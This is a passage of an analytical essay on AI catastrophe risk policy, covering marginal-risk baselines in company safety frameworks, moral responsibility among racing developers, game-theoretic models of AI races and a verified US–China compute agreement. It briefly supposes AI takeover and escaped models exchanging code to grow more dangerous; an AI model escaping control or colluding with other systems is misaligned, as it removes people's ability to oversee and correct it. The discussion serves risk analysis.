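A defender may prefer to compare the minimal plan with a strict plan that nobody will follow. Suppose the strict plan, if adopted, would cut the risk by 25 points, from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the level in careful conditions. The strong minimal plan has an even chance of saving 10 points, so it saves 5 on average. The strict plan would match that if it had a 20 per cent chance of adoption. It would need only a 4 per cent chance to match the weak minimal plan, which saves 1 point on average. Whether the strict plan beats the weak one therefore depends on whether "nobody will follow it" means one chance in a thousand or one in ten.

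The evidence is mixed on whether companies would follow a strict plan. Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause while Stelling and colleagues were writing, so even a company that makes a strict promise may not keep it. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. For each measure in that total, some company has already accepted it, at least on paper. The calculation may be too optimistic, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the top score came from outside the five leading developers, and a company far from the frontier can promise a lot while giving up little. Still, a company may adopt parts of a strict plan, and a fair comparison has to count them.

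The argument is hardest to defend when the plan is compared with whatever else its author could have done. The last section made one such comparison, between planning for reckless conditions and making them less likely. The defense is harder still if other people would have written much the same plan. Suppose the strong plan lowers the total risk by 4 points, but without this author somebody else would have written a version that lowered it by 3.8. The author has then contributed only 0.2 points, and would have done more good on another project if their work there lowered the risk by more than that. The other project has to be judged by what the author would add to it too, since one more volunteer may make little difference to a campaign that already has thousands.

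A plan can therefore be better than nothing without being the best available choice. If the strict plan has a 25 per cent chance of adoption, it saves an average of 6.25 points, compared with 5 for the strong plan, so someone who could promote only one should promote the strict one.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

AI companies face the same problem when they assess their own models. Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is the difference from a baseline. When the baseline is what everyone else is already doing, marginal risk is the risk that one actor adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why marginal risk appeals to companies. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can estimate their absolute probability well, but it may still be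 possible to tell whether a new model makes them more likely. The baseline might be human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides the possible baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use.

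The choice of baseline can greatly change the reported marginal risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 1 per cent without modern AI and 3 per cent with the models already on sale, and a new model would raise it to 3.2 per cent. Its developer can report a marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points against a post-AI baseline or 2.2 points against a pre-AI one. On a post-AI baseline, the next developer starts from 3.2 per cent. Ten releases that each add only 0.2 points would raise the chance from 3 to 5 per cent.

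The result is worse if companies state the permitted increase as a proportion. If each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk can be more than ten times as high after 25 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth when existing models are the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

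Without AI there is no chance of AI takeover, so on a pre-AI baseline the marginal risk of takeover is the whole risk. A developer's contribution can look smaller only if the baseline includes other AI systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense.

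By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks had referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. Williams and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI sets the most conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Meta applies its threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which seems to exempt a model that merely matches what others already offer.

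The studies disagree about when Google DeepMind adopted the idea. Stelling and colleagues find it in the September 2025 framework and say that the previous version had no such provision. Williams and colleagues trace it to that previous version, from February, and quote a line that makes Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Given that line, the idea seems to be older than the September framework.

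These clauses make some sense. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, guarding a second equally capable model may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unguarded model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. A second unsafe model does add to the harm from accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because that harm depends on how many people use an unsafe model. The reasoning is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of causing it, two could double the chance, and several escaped models might exchange code or make one another more dangerous.

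A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Companies find this hard even with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

Transport regulators in Europe also compare new systems with existing ones. Under the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. If an AI company instead takes its least careful rival as the baseline, its standard can fall whenever that rival gets worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

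The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, notes that fixed standards could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a real problem and a reason for the company to want common rules, but it doesn't make the added danger any smaller. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies still use different baselines and warns that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

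### Krueger's objection and the three developers

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks marginal risk is mostly an excuse for building dangerous systems. He imagines a laboratory that experiments on viruses and whose security is so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless doesn't make its staff's own conduct acceptable. People sometimes accept "everyone else is doing it" as a defence, but he doubts they would accept it from someone who puts everybody's life at risk. He also thinks the concept discourages cooperation, because the obvious remedy is for all developers to agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

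His practical objections don't depend on that moral judgement. A company can meet any limit on the marginal risk of a single release by splitting the same progress into smaller releases. If ten companies each add 1 point of risk in a month, the total rises by 10 points. Since there are only about three to ten frontier developers, he reasoned that each one's marginal risk is probably at least a tenth to a third of the total, which is still far too much if the total is a serious chance of human extinction.

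One of his readers showed that this last calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Each would have a 10 per cent chance of aligning it well enough that it doesn't. They are equally likely to get there first, and only the first system matters, because if it is safe it will prevent the others from doing harm. With *n* developers,

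risk = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of them succeeds in building superintelligence.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that if it left, the risk would only fall from 89.28 to 86.4 per cent, so its own contribution is 2.88 points. The three contributions add up to 8.64 points, which leaves 80.64 points, about nine-tenths of the total, not attributed to any developer. Equal shares would be 29.76 points each, more than ten times what each developer counts as its own contribution.

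The missing points come from cases in which more than one developer would have succeeded. Leaving the race makes a difference only if neither of the other two would have built superintelligence. The chance that exactly one of the three would succeed is 9.6 per cent, and nine in ten of those cases end in catastrophe, which gives the 8.64 points. In all the other catastrophes, another developer would have replaced the one that left, with the same poor odds. Each developer therefore has a better excuse for staying when the race is crowded, and a fourth would add less than 0.6 points to the risk of catastrophe.

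Krueger accepted the correction and amended his argument. He noted that the simple division works better when the risks are small. If three developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97 per cent, and each developer's marginal contribution would be 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

He also pointed out that the risks are probably correlated, since developers use similar technology. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence is within reach of all three developers, and otherwise it is within reach of none. The risk is then 72 per cent whether there are one, two or three developers. If any one of the three left, the risk would stay the same, so each one's marginal risk is zero and none of the 72 points is attributed to any of them. The total risk is lower than with independent developers,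 but each developer now has a stronger excuse for continuing, because its own participation adds no risk at all.

Correlation between their chances of alignment would not change the total in this example, because only the first system matters. It would matter in the last section's example, where three companies each had an independent 11 per cent chance of causing a takeover, for a total of almost 30 per cent. If a single shared flaw would make all three systems fail together, the total would be only 11 per cent. Removing one company or fixing the flaw at just one would not lower that total, but fixing it at all three would remove the danger. If developers share most of their weaknesses, a safety plan that one company keeps to itself is therefore worth much less than a plan that all of them can use.

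Even independent developers have less of an excuse than the table may suggest. If a catastrophe kills everyone, 2.88 percentage points amounts to about 240 million expected deaths, which other industries would not consider marginal. A lone developer in this example faces a 72 per cent chance of catastrophe, so Krueger thought even a selfish one would have reason to stay out. He compared this to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperating is worthwhile only for players who trust the others to cooperate.

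### Parfit and Glover on joint harm

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in a 1984 chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". One of the mistakes is to give each person an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. If a fifth joins them, equal shares would credit each person with saving twenty lives. But the four would have saved all the miners anyway, so if the fifth person could have saved ten other people alone, joining the group means that ten more people die.

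By the same reasoning, 2.88 points, not 29.76, is the right figure for predicting what happens if one developer leaves. An equal share of the credit is just as misleading for the author of a safety plan that other people would have written anyway.

Parfit also thought it a mistake to assume that only the effects of a single act can make that act wrong. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shot makes the victim worse off, given the other, but it is absurd to conclude that neither man acted wrongly. Parfit's answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On that view, the three developers can't escape blame for the 80.64 points by showing that each made no difference to those cases.

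Some courts take a similar view. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the other four mines would have made the worker ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the operators liable.

Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that there is never a need to appeal to what people do together, because the effects a person could expect from a single act are enough. If the two gunmen agreed beforehand to shoot, each wrongly made the other more likely to shoot. Without an agreement, much depends on whether holding back could do harm. If it can't, and there is the slightest chance that enough others will also hold back, holding back is the right choice. If it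 could make things worse when others don't join in, each person has to judge what the others are likely to do.

This version is more useful for judging AI companies. In the example with perfect correlation, stopping doesn't raise the risk, and it lowers the risk if the other developers stop too. On Parfit's later view, a developer should stop unless it is certain that the others won't. With independent chances, stopping lowers the risk even if no other developer stops. A developer can justify continuing on these grounds only by showing that the world would be more dangerous without it, which is much harder than showing that its marginal risk is small.

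Philosophers have not settled how to divide responsibility in such cases. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed it is easy to assign responsibility for individual acts when only the total effect of a set of acts is known. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes a continuing dispute over whether ignoring sets of acts is a mistake. On either of Parfit's views, though, the developers bear more responsibility than one would infer from the 2.88 points.

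Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which a Polish journal published in translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that nobody should do the work but correctly says that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

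Glover first deals with harms too small for anyone to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No bandit has now done any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. This fits the accidents that increase with the number of people using unsafe models. It fits a takeover less well, because a takeover either happens or doesn't. Glover treats all-or-nothing outcomes differently, arguing that a vote has no direct effect on an election's result unless it changes who wins.

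For those cases Glover looks at side effects, and he finds many. A scientist who refuses the job could look for more useful work, while the person who takes it instead might not have done anything useful otherwise. Taking the job makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle may make it slightly less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small influences can also grow as people react to each other, in what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival has done so may start or continue such a spiral, and an estimate of marginal risk leaves this out if it assumes that rivals' behaviour won't change.

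Glover doesn't claim that side effects always invalidate the excuse. A scientist with little influence, a large family to support and no other prospects might have a good case for taking the job. But "someone else will do it" isn't enough to justify taking it, because that leaves out the choice's other effects.

### Writing a plan and building a model

The defenders of minimal plans also take other people's recklessness as given, so they may seem to be making the excuse that Krueger attacks. But writing a plan, unlike starting a frontier project, does not add a developer. In the example, the risk is 89.28 per cent before anyone writes the plan. If one of the three developers follows it and doubles its chance of aligning superintelligence from 10 to 20 per cent, the risk falls by about 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the 2.88 points the developer would remove by leaving. If all three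 follow it, the risk falls by 9.9 points. A third developer who joins the other two without a plan raises the risk from 86.4 to 89.28 per cent.

Parfit's original view supports the same distinction. He defined the group that together causes a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, so that it wouldn't include every bystander. The three developers form such a group. An outsider who writes a safety plan isn't part of it, as long as the plan doesn't bring in another developer or make the existing ones more reckless.

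Some people who build frontier models say that they too are lowering the risk. A reader replied to Krueger that nobody justifies such work by its small marginal risk, because people do it believing that they improve the odds. Krueger answered that he was attacking marginal risk as an institutional standard, not any individual's reasons. That leaves the reader's claim unanswered, and a developer that is more careful than its rivals could indeed make the world safer by joining them. In the example, a third developer lowers the total risk if its chance of aligning superintelligence is above about 19 per cent, nearly twice that of the other two. With a 30 per cent chance, it lowers the total from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent, because it will sometimes build superintelligence before a more dangerous rival does.

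That is a possible defence of building a model, but it works only if the developer is right about how much safer it is than its competitors and its arrival doesn't make them hurry. At a 15 per cent chance of alignment, the developer would still be the most careful of the three, but it would raise the total risk. The author of a plan doesn't have to be more careful than anyone else, as long as developers who follow the plan are less dangerous than they would otherwise have been. A company that publishes a good safety plan and also trains a frontier model has to count both effects, because the model may add more risk than the plan removes.

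## Working out when a race can be slowed

The defenders' first premise, that development will proceed regardless, is a claim about incentives. It holds if each developer does better by continuing than by stopping, which depends on what it would gain by winning, what it would lose by coming second and what it expects its rivals to do. The last section's calculations about three developers left out most of this, because they kept each developer's odds the same whatever the others did. Game theory accounts for these factors by specifying the gains and losses and working out what each developer would choose.

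### A race in which everyone chooses how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

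A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skimping on safety.

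Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by 1/µ points, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds a point of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

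*s* = µ / (*en*), so risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, cutting corners never pays and the risk is zero.

They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
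| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More surprisingly, so does ignorance about capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 over the second team allows a safety level of 0.2.

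More teams usually mean more risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The teams in this model can choose how careful to be but can't stop racing, so the model assumes the defenders' first premise and can't be used to test it. It is relevant to their second premise, that conditions will be reckless, because even a race that nobody can leave may be fairly safe if the teams are few and not too hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They were less hopeful about changing µ, which depends mostly on the technology, though they thought researchers might favour technical approaches in which taking risks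 brings little advantage.

A minimal plan could help in that last way. If it halves how much precautions slow a team down, this has the same effect in the model as doubling µ. For five teams with enmity at 1 that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the risk falls from 80 to 60 per cent, although the teams are as hostile as before. This is a good argument for the precautions that the defenders recommend, which slow a team only a little, because they can reduce the risk without any company becoming more responsible.

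It requires every team to understand the danger, as all of them do in this model. Real developers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some might stop if they could.

### Three races with different payoffs

Suppose two sides, A and B, which could be companies or countries, must each either stop or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

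The classic case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 12 by racing instead of 10 by stopping if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 10 each by both stopping. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them. In this case, development continues unless somebody can enforce an agreement.

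Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would probably lose control of what it had built. Nothing else changes, but the game becomes a stag hunt, the one to which Krueger compared the race between developers:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers racing if B races, by 1 to 0, but now prefers stopping if B stops, by 10 to 2. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both race and one where both stop. Two sides that would both rather stop might race for years because neither trusts the other, but they would stop with enough assurance, in which case the defenders' premise is false.

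How much assurance they need depends on the value of racing alone. If A thinks B will stop with probability *q*, stopping is worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should stop if *q* is above one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need to think B at least as likely to stop as to race. At 9.9 A would need to be 91 per cent sure, and above 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of assurance is enough.

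In the third case, A fears AI but B thinks the danger is imaginary. B regards a pause by both sides as a waste of money and a pause by A alone as a chance to win:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 4 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 6 |

B races whatever A does. A knows this, so it expects 0 from pausing and 1 from racing, and it races too, which makes the premise true again. Karnofsky, who doesn't think today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, described most AI builders as much like B. A disbelieving rival like B is harder to deal with than an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, who would sign an agreement that bound both sides. B would refuse one because it expects 6 from the race, though it may be badly wrong about that, and only 4 from the pause.

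### Whether winning is worth much

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for TIME, the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people misjudge what a country could win by racing to build AI. In a classic arms race, a country can at least hope to get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can make a country more likely to lose.

She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person accepts that the ice may break if he sprints, but reasons that Bob might sprint and would be less careful. A developer that enters the race because it trusts itself more than its rivals reasons the same way.

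Grace listed several factors that decide which game the players are in, including how much safety improves by going slower, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. Some of these could raise the payoff for stopping alone, which is 0 in the stag hunt above. If coming second is tolerable and an extra racer adds a lot of danger, stopping alone may be worth more than the 1 that each side gets when both race. A frightened developer should then stop without waiting for any assurance. This is more plausible with few racers, because leaving a crowded race removes little of the risk, as in the last section's example.

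She also separated private payoffs from public ones. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters to researchers and investors who want fame and money. Two companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while the public is in a stag hunt. A government that acts for the public then has reason to stop a race that none of its companies would leave.

Grace argued that AI might not be an arms race, but she didn't try to measure the payoffs. Nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed gave advanced AI at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. So disbelief in the risk is far from universal, though someone can believe there is a 10 per cent risk and still think the prize is worth it.

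In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) took up the same question for countries. Some American writers wanted the United States to race China to superintelligence, and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argued that the case for such a race assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that countries understand this and act rationally to survive. They granted both assumptions and tried to show that racing would then be self-defeating.

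Their first reason is the risk of war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that power's ability to retaliate, so a rival that expects one has grounds to attack the data centres before the project is finished. The project's size would make it hard for the United States to keep secret. Spies might steal the technology, which would remove the rival's reason to attack but also most of the American lead. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

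A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is some evidence for the assumption that rivals would notice the threat. It is much less certain that they would go to war over it.

The next reason is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely this is, but they argued that the risk is greater if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military would be the worst possible AI to lose control of. For the lead to be decisive, AI would also have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it.

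Finally, even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A coup would become much easier, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

If all this is right, winning is worth little and the race is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The stag hunt payoffs above are theirs, but their table describes that game only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, restraint is best whatever the rival does, which fits Grace's more hopeful possibility better than it fits their text.

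They conceded that a country might know the risk and still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which it considers just as bad as a catastrophe. It will therefore go ahead. But if an agreement cut the 20 per cent to 5, it would hold back, even though it still thought building superintelligence was just as dangerous. The example leaves out war and coups, which would make racing look worse.

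The trap applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains has a reason to compete and much less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. China may be competing in this way. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aimed to spread AI through the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence.

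If so, the United States has less to fear from holding back on superintelligence than advocates of a race suppose. But China may still not welcome a pause. Its military researchers may fear American AI as a weapon, and its officials may want AI as a tool, without either group worrying much about losing control of their own systems. Such a government would closely resemble the disbelieving rival, except that it would also have reason to fear losing the race.

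### What a verified agreement would change

Inspections reduce what a cheat can expect to gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing while the other side stops is worth 12. Suppose the other side has a probability *d* of catching the cheat in time and going back to racing, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 12 − 11*d* on average, so keeping the agreement, which is worth 10, is better if *d* is above 18 per cent. Fairly weak inspections would therefore turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 50, however, the inspectors would need an 82 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time.

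Inspections alone would not persuade the disbelieving rival to pause. Even if it were certain to be caught cheating, it would get 6 from the resumed race and only 4 from the pause. If it expected to do badly in the race, with a payoff of 3 instead of 6 when both sides race, it would prefer the pause even without believing in the danger. But it would still be tempted to cheat, and inspectors would need an 89 per cent chance of catching it to deter it.

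The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, relies on a similar incentive. In its scenario, China agrees to a deal in 2029 partly because it shares some of America's fears and partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. *AI 2040* says that whichever company leads the race probably won't slow down on its own. It therefore accepts the defenders' premise for a single company but rejects it for two governments acting together. It also agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but declines to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship.

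The deal is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* describes three steps. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. Then they find the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. Sales records should lead to the rest. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install equipment that shows what the other side is doing. Both countries then raise a common limit on how capable AI may be.

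Inspectors are expected to account for 98.5 per cent of a country's chips, so the country could hide 1.5 per cent, or about one for every 66 in the open. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. The agreement lasts about 11 years before superintelligence arrives in 2040, which may leave little room for error. *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial uncertainty in the modelling of secret projects.

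Smuggling is one reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent figure. The Romanian news report *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) describes a secret campaign by China's spy agency to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. Sales records are unreliable for tracking chips bought under a false name. If inspectors found 95 per cent instead of 98.5, the hidden stock would be more than three times as large.

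Cheating with ordinary devices looks less practical. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful attempt to spread training across many locations has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

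A more efficient way of training AI would be a bigger problem, because a small number of hidden chips could then be enough. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader therefore wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research and to keep Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could use it in secret. Each would have to fear AI enough not to use the breakthrough even though the other might, which takes far more fear than signing a deal that inspectors can check.

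The AI Futures Project expects Plan A to slow this kind of progress but not stop it, and arms control agreements don't last forever. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026. The project therefore wants to finish within a decade or two.

If a deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if there had never been one. Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres while they limit research. The AI researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra computing power "dry tinder", because a government that left the deal could quickly use it for dangerous research, and leaving becomes more tempting as the data centres grow. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests limiting computing power instead, which would also be easier to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation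 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a further reason to worry about collapse. Plan A makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This is safe while the limit holds, because nobody can get ahead by cutting corners. If the limit failed, many closely matched teams would be racing with full knowledge of one another. With µ and enmity both at 1, the risk in the model is 67 per cent for two such teams and 96 per cent for 24. Plan A would guard against collapse through "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that a country that broke the deal could expect to lose its data centres.

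The verification technology isn't fully developed, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it will take one or two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more doubtful because the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track, yet its scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that some agreements on AI could be verified, but that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Research now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to each side's secrets.

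The largest assumption is that the United States would sign. In the scenario, according to *Introducing Plan A*, America "makes only good choices", while all other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that serves their interests. Plan A can therefore explain why China would sign, but not why the United States would. The United States is ahead, so it would give up the most by accepting a tie. If its leaders doubt the danger, the United States is itself the disbelieving rival, and one that expects to win. Friedman adds that the concessions needed to attract China may be unacceptable in Washington. American leaders could still be interested, since AI was at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

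Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, so this assumption is legitimate, but it limits what the plan can show about the defenders' premise. A detailed path to careful conditions is evidence that reckless development isn't inevitable, but it is little evidence of how likely anyone is to take that path.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington wants such a deal and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that Beijing agrees. Suppose also a 50 per cent chance that verification is ready in time and an 80 per cent chance that the deal then holds long enough. The chance that all four conditions are met is 4 per cent. Ensuring that verification is ready would double it to 8 per cent. Those 4 extra percentage points would do slightly more good than the weak plan in the earlier example but far less than the strong one. If the chance that Washington wants a deal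 is only 5 per cent, the same work on verification adds 1 percentage point.

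## Checking what developers and governments have done about slowing down

The payoffs in the last section were invented, so they show when a race could slow down but not whether this one will. The record of companies and governments since 2023 is better evidence, though much of it consists of statements and promises. A chief executive gives up nothing by saying that AI should slow down, and can break a promise to do so. A company that delays a training run loses something immediately, so a delay is stronger evidence of how it will behave under pressure.

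### Technologies that people held back

Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. Many people who take AI development as given also believe that nobody can do so for long. Grace's examples include nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering, which seem to have substantial economic value but have advanced or spread far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics.

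Early genetic engineering resembles AI most closely in how the restraint began, because in both fields the people who raised the alarm were the people doing the research. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating new diseases. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, after which researchers worked under guidelines that still ruled out some experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public money, so the agencies that funded them could insist on the rules. But the biologists had almost nothing to sell yet, and a rival who got ahead would win a prize rather than a market or a war. The moratorium was also short, and genetic engineering went on to become a large industry. Asilomar is therefore a poor precedent for stopping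 dangerous research, though it is a good one for making such research more careful.

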